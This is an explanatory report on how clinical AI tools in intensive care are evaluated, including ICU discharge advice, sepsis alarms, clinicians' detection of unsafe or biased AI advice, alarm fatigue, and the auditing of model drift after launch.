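The most realistic published test of LLM advice is an Istanbul study, *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions* (Turan, Baydemir and colleagues, 2026), which enrolled 398 patients between September 2024 and May 2025. The researchers gave each patient's details to two models, asked whether the patient could leave intensive care, and hid the answers from the doctors. One was a custom version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-4 and instructed to follow discharge guidelines. The other was Gemini 2.5 Flash in its default form.

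ChatGPT agreed with the doctors in 87.2% of cases and Gemini in 66.3%. ChatGPT would have discharged 17 of the 157 patients whom the doctors kept, and would have kept 34 of the 241 whom they discharged. Gemini would have discharged only six of the 157, but would have kept more than half of the 241. Only ChatGPT had the customised set-up, so the comparison cannot show which underlying model is better.

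The 87.2% is less impressive than it looks because many of the decisions were easy. For patients who later died in intensive care, the researchers used data from the day before death. Ninety-six of the patients who stayed were on a ventilator, and none of those who left were. A rule that kept every ventilated patient in intensive care and discharged everyone else would have agreed with the doctors in 84.7% of cases.

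Turan and colleagues planned a separate analysis of borderline patients, who needed neither a ventilator nor drugs to support their circulation but were not obviously well. The published percentages imply that there were 125 such patients, of whom the doctors kept 23. ChatGPT would have discharged ten of those 23. It agreed with the doctors on 77.6% of the borderline patients, while discharging all of them would have matched the doctors' decisions in 81.6% of cases.

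"Prospective" describes how the researchers enrolled patients. It does not mean that both models ran at the bedside throughout. Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash in spring 2025, so its answers for patients enrolled before then must have come later. The study used the doctors' decisions as the reference standard. No discharged patient returned to intensive care within 24 hours, which suggests that the discharges were safe in the short term but does not show whether some of the other patients could have left sooner.

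Treatment advice has had even less realistic testing. *RealICU*, the benchmark described earlier, grades actions with hindsight, but it uses past records.

### A randomised trial

The trial NCT07293078 would be a large step forward because doctors would see the AI's advice while treating patients. It is led by Eric Silverman, who worked on the ChatGPT-4 study of admission diagnoses. According to a copy of the registry entry published by Syfrah (2025), the trial would enrol 1,000 adults, starting at two community hospitals. ChatGPT-5 would suggest diagnoses and treatments at admission, and the team would see its output for half of the patients. When the entry was last updated, in December 2025, the trial was not yet recruiting and was due to run from January 2026 to June 2029.

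The main outcome is the share of patients with at least one clinically important error in diagnosis or treatment during the first week. Assessors will judge this without knowing which patients had AI advice. The researchers also plan to run the model for the control group and hide its output from the treating teams. If they do this for every control patient, they could compare how often teams make the same mistakes as the model with and without seeing its advice. This would come close to measuring the reviewer detection rate.

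The trial randomises individual patients, so doctors may apply what they learn from ChatGPT-5 to patients in the control group. It excludes patients with essential information missing at admission, which is common in emergencies. Deaths within 90 days are a secondary outcome, and the trial is probably too small to show whether the advice reduces them. If 20% of control patients died, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to about 13%, a far larger effect than advice at admission seems likely to have.

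### What happened with sepsis alarms

Older predictive software offers a precedent for monitoring. In 2018 Epic, a maker of electronic health records, released a model that warned staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs. Early treatment of sepsis can save lives. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

The Epic sepsis model failed an external validation. At the usual alarm threshold, it detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alarms were correct, according to the summary in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. Other hospitals also had disappointing results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled data on 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. AUROC is the chance that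 the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so the alarm adds little new information.

COMPOSER, a model from the University of California San Diego, has a better record. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) reports a 17% relative fall in hospital deaths among sepsis patients after two emergency departments began using COMPOSER. The evaluation compared periods before and after the alarm was introduced, without randomising anyone, so other improvements in sepsis care may have contributed.

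Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it performed better than the first version in all four. But when they set it to detect 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. The score needed to reach that detection rate ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a threshold copied from another hospital could work badly. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

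Shashikumar and colleagues added an LLM to COMPOSER, which calculates a sepsis risk score every hour from vital signs, blood results and other structured data. A score above 0.75 sets off an alarm. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, the LLM, Mixtral 8x7B, searches the patient's notes for symptoms and signs, and a formula uses them to rank sepsis against 18 conditions that resemble it. The alarm goes off if sepsis is among the top five and the LLM has found a suspected bacterial infection.

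Researchers ran the system silently in the two emergency departments for six weeks in 2024. It detected 70.8% of sepsis cases, the same as COMPOSER alone, while the share of alarms that were correct rose from 25.1% to 58.2%. The LLM read notes, not monitor signals, and the system used it only about ten times a day. The system performed far worse when the LLM judged the doubtful cases directly, without the formula.

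Two choices in the study make the system look better. The study included only patients with at least one score above 0.5, which left out any patients with sepsis whom COMPOSER had missed entirely. According to the paper's description of the scoring, a patient without sepsis also counted as a false alarm only if the system ranked sepsis first, even though a top-five ranking was enough to trigger an alarm. Staff might therefore have seen more false alarms than the study counted.

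### Why most alarms can be false

Rare events cause the same problem for alarms as rare errors do for software that checks radiology reports. Suppose a tool checks 20 patients every hour, making 480 checks a day, for signs that they are about to deteriorate. The patient is about to deteriorate in 2% of checks, and the tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%.

| | About to deteriorate | Not about to deteriorate | All checks |
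|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 7.7 | 23.5 | 31.2 |
| No alarm | 1.9 | 446.9 | 448.8 |
| Total per day | 9.6 | 470.4 | 480 |

Staff would get about 31 alarms a day, of which 7.7 (25%) would be true. Perfect sensitivity would raise that share only to 29%, while improving specificity from 95% to 99% would raise it to 62% and cut alarms to about 12 a day.

The preceding figures are invented but plausible. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (2021) reports that COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour when tested on intensive care patients at another hospital. In a full 20-bed unit, that would be about 21 a day, compared with 142 for a simpler neural network. *Transforming sepsis management* argues that AUROC is therefore not enough, and that researchers should also report sensitivity and the share of alarms that are correct at the threshold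 a hospital would use.

### What else a monitoring test has to measure

To be tested, a generative AI model that monitors patients must first produce predictions specific enough to score as right or wrong. "Trending worse" is too vague, but researchers can check whether a patient "will need more blood pressure support within four hours". They would then have to deal with four problems that hardly arise when a model drafts a single X-ray report.

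A correct alarm is of little use if it comes too late. Wong and colleagues found that correct alarms came a median of 1.9 to 10.3 hours before patients met the criteria for sepsis, depending on the health system. They came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, which is a better measure of what the alarm adds. The spread of these times matters as much as the median. In one system, the median was 3.4 hours, but at least a quarter of the correct alarms gave essentially no warning.

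Data may be missing or late. Epic advises ignoring its second model's scores in the first hour if there is no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, so the published accuracy does not cover some of the patients who became ill fastest. The LLM version of COMPOSER cannot assess a doubtful case until somebody has started writing a note.

A fair test would give a model only what was in the record at the time, then delay or remove some results to see how its output changes. COMPOSER can withhold a score when a patient's data look too unfamiliar. A language model might instead write a fluent account of a trend based on two old readings. Testers should therefore check whether the account states, for example, that the latest potassium result is six hours old.

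When a model scores the same patient repeatedly, its measured accuracy depends on whether researchers count patients or individual scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) points out that many studies take each patient's highest score and check whether that patient ever developed sepsis. Counted this way, 13% to 26% of the second Epic model's warnings were correct, but only 2% to 4% of individual scores above the threshold preceded sepsis within four hours. The second figure may matter more to a nurse responding to a warning.

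More frequent checks can also produce more alarms. Epic's model calculates a score every 15 minutes. At that rate, the tool in the worked example would produce about 125 alarms a day unless the hospital silenced repeats. Testers would need to grade the whole series of hourly summaries, because a model that reads its own earlier text could repeat one mistake for hours.

Treatment can change the outcome that the model predicts. If an alarm prompts early antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, a successful warning looks like a false alarm. An alarm can also help make its own prediction come true, because the usual research definition of sepsis depends partly on whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, and the alarm can prompt those orders. Staff could see the second Epic model's alerts during the validation, so either effect could have influenced the results.

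Silent testing prevents alarms from influencing care, but doctors still treat patients on their own judgement. Two clinicians reviewed 50 false alarms from the LLM version of COMPOSER and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Treatment may have prevented sepsis in some of those patients, while others may never have been at risk. A trial that randomised which patients' alarms staff could see would show whether patients do better when staff see the alarms, but not which patients avoided sepsis because of treatment.

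## Can intensive care staff check AI output in time?

Intensive care staff can often catch an AI error in time if it is obvious and somebody has already assessed the patient. In the most realistic experiment so far, intensive care doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe drug doses recommended by AI. But those doses were extreme, and the doctors were not rushed. A misleading summary at the end of a night shift is much harder to catch, and researchers have barely studied this.

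### Before, during or after

Staff can approve an AI output before anyone acts on it, override the system while it runs, or audit its outputs afterwards. The best choice depends mainly on how soon a mistake could hurt the patient.

A shift summary does no harm until somebody acts on it, which may be hours later, so staff usually have time to approve it first. An audit might show that summaries keep leaving out changes in sedation, but it would come too late for patients whose summaries staff had already acted on.

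A wrong dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, can do harm within minutes, so a clinician should approve any large change before the pump delivers it. Small changes are handled differently. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) points out that doctors usually set a target and let the bedside nurse adjust the dose within a reasonable range. Software could in principle make the same small adjustments while a nurse stood ready to stop it, but that safeguard fails if the nurse spends ten minutes with another patient.

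Staff cannot approve a deterioration alarm before it sounds, because the delay would defeat its purpose. They review it by going to the patient and deciding whether to act. When the system misses a deterioration, staff have no alarm to review, so only an audit can show how many it missed.

| Output | How soon harm can follow | Approval before action | Override | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift summary | Usually hours | Best option | Little use once the text is written | Finds repeated omissions |
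| Vasopressor dose | Minutes | Needed for large changes | Possible for small changes with a nurse present | Too late for this patient |
| Deterioration alarm | Minutes to hours | Defeats the purpose | Staff can dismiss a false alarm | Finds missed deteriorations |

### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

Festor and colleagues tested 38 intensive care doctors in a simulation suite at Imperial College London, with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six simulated patients with sepsis and chose hourly doses of fluid and a vasopressor for each one before seeing an AI recommendation. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe, with far too much or too little of one or both treatments. After seeing each recommendation, the doctors could revise their doses. They then said whether they would stop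 the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the recommendation.

If 50 in every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors who behaved this way would stop about 42 of them and let eight through. They would also stop about 276 safe ones. Stopping a safe recommendation takes up time, but it is not necessarily a mistake, because nobody knows the ideal dose in sepsis.

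Doctors in a real hospital would probably catch fewer unsafe doses than those in the simulation did. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses may have inflated the result, and that the simulation lacked the time pressure and competing demands of a real unit. The doctors had also chosen their own doses first, which gave them something to compare the advice with.

The AI screen included four types of explanation for each recommendation, such as the patient data that had influenced it most and the predicted change in the risk of death. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. Their gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. They looked at the explanations slightly more when the advice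 was unsafe, but the difference could be due to chance, and the study was too small to rule out a real effect. Doctors rated the explanations as useful, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they looked at it.

The doctors did not look back at the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice. Festor and colleagues take this as a sign that the doctors were not investigating why the advice might be wrong. But they had assessed the patient only minutes earlier, so they may already have known enough to reject the advice.

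The same group found little benefit from explanations in an earlier computer-based experiment with 86 intensive care doctors. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports that AI advice shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour, or 85 ml with an explanation. Doctors took about 80 seconds per case either way. The experiment did not measure whether doctors recognised bad advice.

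### Changing the advice instead of rejecting it

A doctor can also accept part of a recommendation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult sepsis cases with advice from a working but imperfect model. The model found similar past patients and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. Five specialists had already rated every treatment option without seeing the model's advice.

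Always following the single recommendation would have led physicians to a top-rated treatment in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw the recommendation chose a top-rated treatment in 56.3%, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. When the advice was poor, physicians often chose a similar but better plan, for example by accepting the advice on fluids and changing the vasopressor. But they did not reliably tell good advice from bad. Seeing the recommendation made them more likely to choose its exact plan whether the advice was good or poor, with no significant difference between the two.

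Other physicians saw two or three options to consider, and they chose a top-rated treatment 47.9% of the time, about the same as without AI. One complained, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." The American device exemption favours lists of options over a single answer. These results are only weak evidence against that preference, because the difference between the two formats could be due to chance. Physicians who saw a list of treatments to avoid chose a top-rated treatment in 42.9% of decisions, clearly worse than those who saw a single recommendation.

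In a separate analysis of 6,928 past patients, the model's recommendations scored better overall than the doctors' original decisions, but the advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. Those may be the cases in which doctors most want help. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians, too few to represent the profession, were sceptical of AI advice on routine first steps in sepsis and more receptive to it on harder decisions, such as choosing a vasopressor. A hospital should not assume that a tool with good average results is safe for its most difficult patients.

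### Deliberately biased diagnoses

Wrong advice did more damage in the randomised study of biased AI mentioned earlier, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). The study concerned acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. Its 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each was due to assess nine written cases with chest X-rays and judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

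Some of the AI predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a model that rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction. A biased model's heatmap could highlight something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

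| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% |

The heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm. Based on these figures, the benefit of the standard model without heatmaps would outweigh the harm of the biased model only if fewer than about one in five predictions were biased.

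This is consistent with the Imperial result. An extreme dose looks wrong to an experienced doctor, but pneumonia is a reasonable diagnosis for an 85-year-old who is short of breath. The participants were also general hospital clinicians, not intensive care specialists. A generated summary that wrongly calls a patient "improving" is probably harder to spot than an extreme dose because, like the pneumonia diagnosis, it sounds plausible.

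### Alarm fatigue

Intensive care staff already receive more warnings than they can investigate. Alarm fatigue is the slower or weaker response that develops when people hear too many alarms, most of them false or unimportant. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. It reports 187 audible alarms per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and found 88.8% were false.

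Even a true alarm may not need a response. The checked alarms included 168 genuine episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous heart rhythm, but 93% ended too soon to need treatment.

The alarm load seems to vary between hospitals. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* reports about 123 alarms per bed per day in ordinary units and 142 to 157 in units set up for COVID-19 patients. For *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, observers in two units counted 723 alarms during 43 half-hour sessions, or one every 107 seconds. This is almost exactly the median time that physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study needed for one treatment decision.

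Nurses responded effectively to 42% of these alarms, according to *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting it and then dealing with the cause or telling a doctor. Nurses responded late to the other alarms, or silenced, ignored or switched them off without investigating. A training manual raised the share of effective responses only from 39% to 47%.

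When most alarms are false, ignoring some of them is understandable, but it can be fatal. Drew and colleagues recount the death of an American patient whose monitor had repeatedly signalled a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing the alarms.

Generated warnings could add a lot of work even if they added few alarms. The invented monitoring tool described earlier produced 31 warnings a day in a 20-bed unit. At 123 alarms per bed, the unit would already have 2,460 a day, so the tool would add only about 1%. But a nurse can judge some monitor alarms at a glance, whereas she or he would have to read a written warning and compare it with the record. If that took two minutes, 31 warnings would take about an hour a day, three quarters of it spent on false warnings. If the tool checked every 15 minutes, it would produce 125 warnings a day, which would take more than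 four hours to review.

A model could instead combine related alarms into one message. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* (Cheungpasitporn, Thongprayoon and Kashani) describes systems that would use monitor readings, blood results and notes to put alerts in context. Fewer interruptions would be welcome, but the hospital should keep the original alarms for immediate dangers until tests show that the combined message does not leave those dangers out.

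### Nurses, nights and handover

Someone who cared for the patient during a shift is the best person to check the summary of it. In the invented pneumonia case, the nurse who raised the sedation at 4 a.m. would notice immediately that the summary omitted the increase. A doctor returning at 8 a.m. after three days off would have no reason to suspect an omission.

Cheungpasitporn and colleagues suggest that AI could write handover notes covering the last 12 hours, subject to a clinician's approval. Omissions would be easier to catch if the outgoing nurse and doctor approved the note before leaving, rather than the incoming staff, though they will be tired and keen to go home. The handover conversation is a further check because the nurse may mention something the note left out, such as that the patient was fighting the ventilator. A hospital would lose that check if it let the note replace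 the conversation.

Nobody seems to have tested AI summaries at handover or on a night shift, but the Imperial study suggests why nights could be riskier. Junior doctors stopped 79% of the unsafe recommendations, or 94% if requests for a senior opinion are counted. They wanted a second opinion in 70% of cases, while senior doctors wanted one in 28%. If the senior doctor is asleep at home, a junior may hesitate to call or have to act before getting an answer. Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may be suitable for junior doctors only when senior advice is available.

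In the study of the alarm manual, about 60% of alarms sounded during morning shifts, when doctors do their rounds and nurses carry out many procedures. Staff reading a summary prepared for the round would therefore have to divide their attention at the time of day when alarms are most frequent.

Most of these experiments tested doctors, yet the bedside nurse usually adjusts the vasopressor and hears the alarm first. Nurses may also have to choose between alarms from different patients, as *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* notes. In the Imperial simulation, the researcher playing the nurse tried to change each doctor's decision about one unsafe recommendation. Only two of the 38 doctors gave way and accepted unsafe advice, and both were junior. The study did not test the more useful situation, in which a nurse doubts the advice and tries to persuade a doctor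 to reject it.

### Built-in limits or bedside judgement?

Some researchers doubt that a clinician's presence is enough to make AI safe. *From model failure to system harm* cites researchers who argue that reviewers also need room to think, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. If they lack these, it is safer to limit what the tool can recommend or do.

If an AI tool made a recommendation for each clinical action, at the 22-minute average interval in *RealICU*, a doctor covering ten patients would receive one every 132 seconds. Reviewing each for 106 seconds, the median in the American sepsis experiment, would take 80% of the doctor's time. If each review took 5.4 minutes, the time the eye-tracked doctors at Imperial spent on each patient, the work would require more than two doctors. These times include assessing an unfamiliar patient, so a doctor who knows the patient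 would be quicker, but approving every output still looks unrealistic.

The best-documented attempt to build limits into such a system involves the AI Clinician, an older system that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses for sepsis. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazardous choices, such as giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient whose blood pressure is already high, and retrained the system with a penalty for each. In past records, clinicians had made these choices at 2.2% of decision points. The original AI would have recommended them at 2.0% and the retrained version at 1.9%.

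That is a small improvement, and a penalty during training only discourages a dangerous choice. A separate rule that blocks the dose would be more reliable, if experts can agree on the rule. One of the four hazards was giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure, which clinicians had done in 54% of such cases. Some of those decisions may have been mistakes, but in others the doctor may have tolerated low pressure in a patient who was otherwise fairly well, and a rigid rule would override both kinds of decision.

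Limits are harder to apply to text. Cheungpasitporn and colleagues propose putting them in the prompt, for example by telling a model not to correct a patient's sodium level by more than a set amount in 24 hours. A model may not follow the instruction, as when one of the Mainz models exceeded its word limit. Separate software can check a sodium target or require a summary to include any change in sedation, but it cannot easily determine whether "improving" is a fair description of the patient.

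Drudi, Matta and colleagues, in *On the Purpose of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*, argue that AI should take over data-heavy work such as summarising and forecasting, and leave the final judgement to the clinician at the bedside. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians assess the patient before seeing the AI's advice, pause when their assessment conflicts with it, and practise with deliberately wrong recommendations.

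The strongest evidence for this position is that doctors in the Imperial simulation stopped most unsafe doses and the American physicians did far better than the advice they received. The strongest evidence against relying on judgement alone is the respiratory failure study. Unaided judgement also has limits, since physicians without AI chose a top-rated sepsis treatment less than half the time.

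The two positions can be combined. Hard limits suit doses that almost any specialist would reject, and with them in place staff would not have to catch the most dangerous errors at a glance. Staff would still need to judge everything within those limits, including whether the patient is ready to come off the ventilator.

Hardly any of this evidence comes from generative AI. The Imperial researchers wrote their recommendations by hand, the American sepsis model chose from a fixed set of treatments, the respiratory failure models predicted diagnoses, and the alarms came from conventional monitors. The closest evidence from generative AI is the trial described earlier, in which planted errors in an LLM's advice misled physicians, but the physicians were reviewing written cases outside intensive care. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent text increases automation bias, but notes that the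 studies in that review did not test this directly.

Agreement between an LLM and a doctor is also less reassuring than it seems. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* points out that both usually work from the same incomplete data, so they can make the same mistake. If nobody recorded that a patient was given extra sedation, the model and the doctor reading the chart will both miss it, but the night nurse might know.

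## What has to be checked after a tool is in use?

A test before launch measures one version of a tool on one group of patients. The tool's performance may then drift, or change over time, because of new patients, practices or model versions. The clinicians who check its output can also become more skilled or more trusting. A hospital therefore has to keep measuring both the tool's error rate and the share of errors that reviewers catch. The cheapest monitoring methods provide little information about the share caught. A tumour board may need most of a year to detect a doubling of the error rate.

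### What changes after launch

In comments to the FDA, the American College of Radiology (2025), the main professional body for American radiologists, says a hospital should retest an imaging tool after certain changes. These include new scanners or software, a different imaging protocol, and new kinds of patients, for example after the hospital buys a clinic. In oncology, a new guideline can make a tool's recommendation wrong even if the model and the patients have not changed. If an intensive care unit moves its sedation records to a screen that the software does not read, every summary the software writes will leave out those records.

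The underlying model can also change. Many device makers build on another company's model, which that company may update on its own schedule. Arnold & Porter note that the FDA is asking how makers should detect and evaluate such updates. The FDA's quality rules require new testing after a design change, but Lenz points out that generative AI can drift without a distinct design change.

### Old models in new studies

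Almost all the clinical studies of general-purpose models described so far tested versions that their makers have since replaced.

| Maker | Versions in the clinical studies | Leading version on sale in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (intensive care discharge), GPT-4o (tumour boards), GPT-4.1 (CT impressions), GPT-5.1 (intensive care diagnoses), GPT-5.2 (pancreatic cancer) | GPT-6.2 Astra |
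| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet (intensive care notes), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (liver, pancreas and bile duct cancers), Claude Opus 4.8 (breast cancer) | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 (liver cancer), Gemini 2.5 Flash (intensive care discharge), Gemini 3 Pro (liver, pancreas and bile duct cancers) | Gemini 4 |

The newer versions are probably better on average, but a hospital also needs to know how their errors differ. In the study of simulated rounds, the newer Claude model omitted fewer facts but wrote longer notes with more commission errors. Suppose an old model gets 12 of 300 test cases wrong and its replacement gets nine wrong. If the old model handled six of those nine correctly, clinicians will meet errors they had no reason to expect, even though the total has fallen. The hospital should compare the two versions case by case as well as in total.

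The test cases, reference answers, scoring rules and list of known dangerous errors can carry over to a new version of the tool, but the measured error rate and alarm thresholds cannot. The rate at which reviewers catch errors carries over poorly, because it depends partly on the tool's accuracy and the kinds of errors it makes.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) advises device makers to negotiate notice of changes and version pinning, which keeps a product on a fixed version of the model. Pinning gives a hospital time to test the replacement, but only until the developer retires the old version. Waiting can also leave a weaker model in use, as happened when many organisations kept Epic's first sepsis model long after the second came out.

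### Rerunning a fixed test set

The quickest way to notice that a model has changed is to test it on the same cases again. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices through FDA review, has proposed doing this every night in case a cloud supplier changes a model without warning. Because the cases stay the same, a drop in the score cannot be due to a different mix of patients.

A test set of last year's X-rays cannot reveal a problem with a scanner that the hospital installed this year. Its reference answers also go out of date when guidelines change. If the test set is public, a new model may have been trained on the answers, so a hospital should keep its own set private.

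Scores can also vary by chance, because a model may answer the same case differently each time, as GPT-4o often did with the South Korean tumour board cases. A hospital should run the test several times before launch to measure how much the score varies when nothing has changed.

### Reviewing a random sample

Clinicians can grade a random sample of the tool's recent outputs, which covers current patients, scanners and guidelines. They should form their own view of each case before reading the draft. To measure the share of errors that the reviewing clinician caught, they need both the original draft and the version that clinician approved.

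The detection rate, the share of wrong drafts that radiologists correct, takes far more cases to measure because only the wrong drafts count towards it. Suppose auditors grade 1,000 drafts and find 40 wrong, of which radiologists had corrected 30. The detection rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 86%, so auditors could easily miss a fall from 80% to 65%.

### Tracking edits and overrides

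Software can log every edit at almost no cost, but a falling edit rate may mean either better drafts or less careful reviewers. In this invented example, reviewers correct half as many drafts as before in both cases:

| | Drafts with an error | Errors corrected | Drafts corrected | Drafts still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 4% | 80% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Better drafts | 2% | 80% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
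| Less careful reviewers | 4% | 40% | 1.6% | 2.4% |

The log includes only the fourth column. Corrections fall by the same amount in the last two rows, but six times as many wrong drafts get through in the last row as in the row above it. The American College of Radiology warns that alert volume and overnight use affect override rates through fatigue and automation bias, even if the model stays the same. A sudden change in edits is still a good reason to investigate. To test whether reviewers catch errors as often as before, the hospital could occasionally give them past cases with planted errors.

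Monitoring systems also track how often the AI agrees with the radiologist's final report, which the college calls the primary clinical reference standard. This works reasonably well for software that marks possible findings separately, but badly for software that drafts the report. In that case the final report is an edited copy of the AI's draft, so any error the radiologist misses counts as agreement.

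### A second model as judge

An LLM can grade far more outputs than clinicians can. Innolitics suggests that people grade 1,000 of 10,000 reports and use those grades to train an LLM to judge the rest. In a discussion paper, the FDA asks whether software could do some of the monitoring, and expects an LLM judge to meet the same standards of independence as a human one. Like the software that checks single reports, an LLM judge may share the drafting model's weaknesses or have no access to the scan.

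Even with a good judge, the share of drafts flagged may barely change when errors become much more common. Suppose the judge flags 90% of wrong drafts and 5% of correct ones. If 1% of drafts are wrong, it flags 5.9% of all drafts (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05). If 2% are wrong, it flags 6.7%. A change in writing style could easily produce a difference that small, so clinicians should check the flagged drafts and a random sample of the unflagged ones.

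The judge may receive updates too. If its scores change just after an update, the hospital can have the old and new versions grade the same stored drafts, provided the old one is still available.

### How many cases an audit needs

A tool may still make errors even if an audit of a small sample finds none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so if auditors find no errors in 300 cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. This assumes that they notice every error. If they notice only 80% of errors, the upper bound rises to about 1.2%.

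Detecting a change takes more cases. To detect a rise from a known baseline p₀ to a new rate p₁, an audit needs approximately

n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the rise. For a rise from 1% to 2%, n is about 980 cases. For a rise from 1% to 5%, it is only about 110, a figure that comes from an exact calculation because the approximation is poor for so few errors.

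| If clinicians review every case | Volume | Rise from 1% to 2% | Rise from 1% to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology drafts | 500 a day | 2 days | Under a day |
| Intensive care summaries | 20 a day | 7 weeks | 6 days |
| Tumour board cases | 20 a week | 49 weeks | 6 weeks |

A tumour board could therefore notice within two months that a new model was failing badly, but a smaller deterioration could take nearly a year to detect. By then the vendor may have replaced the model again, and the sample would mix several versions.

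These figures are optimistic because they treat the 1% baseline as exact. If the hospital has to estimate the baseline from its own sample, it needs about 2,320 cases before the change and the same number after it. Checking a subgroup takes even longer. If a tenth of the patients have a rare cancer, a tumour board would need more than nine years to collect 980 such cases.

Few hospitals would review every case. At three minutes per X-ray, 980 drafts would take a radiologist 49 hours. If the department reviewed a random 5% of its drafts, or 25 a day, reaching 980 would take 39 days. By then it would have produced about 19,600 drafts, roughly 390 of them wrong at the new error rate. If it reviewed every draft, it would reach 980 after about 20 wrong ones. Sampling saves the auditors' time but exposes more patients to errors before anyone notices the change.

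### Learning from what happens to patients

Patient outcomes can reveal errors that both the tool and its reviewers missed. In radiology, the hospital can compare the tool's draft X-ray report with a later CT scan. But the draft may influence who gets a CT. If it misses a nodule and the radiologist signs it, the patient's doctor has less reason to order a CT, and the hospital may never count the error. Scans that patients have later for unrelated reasons are less affected by this bias.

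In oncology, the most important outcomes arrive too late to guide decisions about a particular model. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so even the first patients whose doctors consulted it will not have five years of follow-up until 2029. Hospitals can use earlier signs of trouble, such as a pharmacist's query, a treatment canceled because of poor kidney function, or a plan that the tumor board reverses at its next meeting. These signs all depend on somebody noticing a problem, so a plausible treatment that is slightly worse than the best one would not produce any of them.

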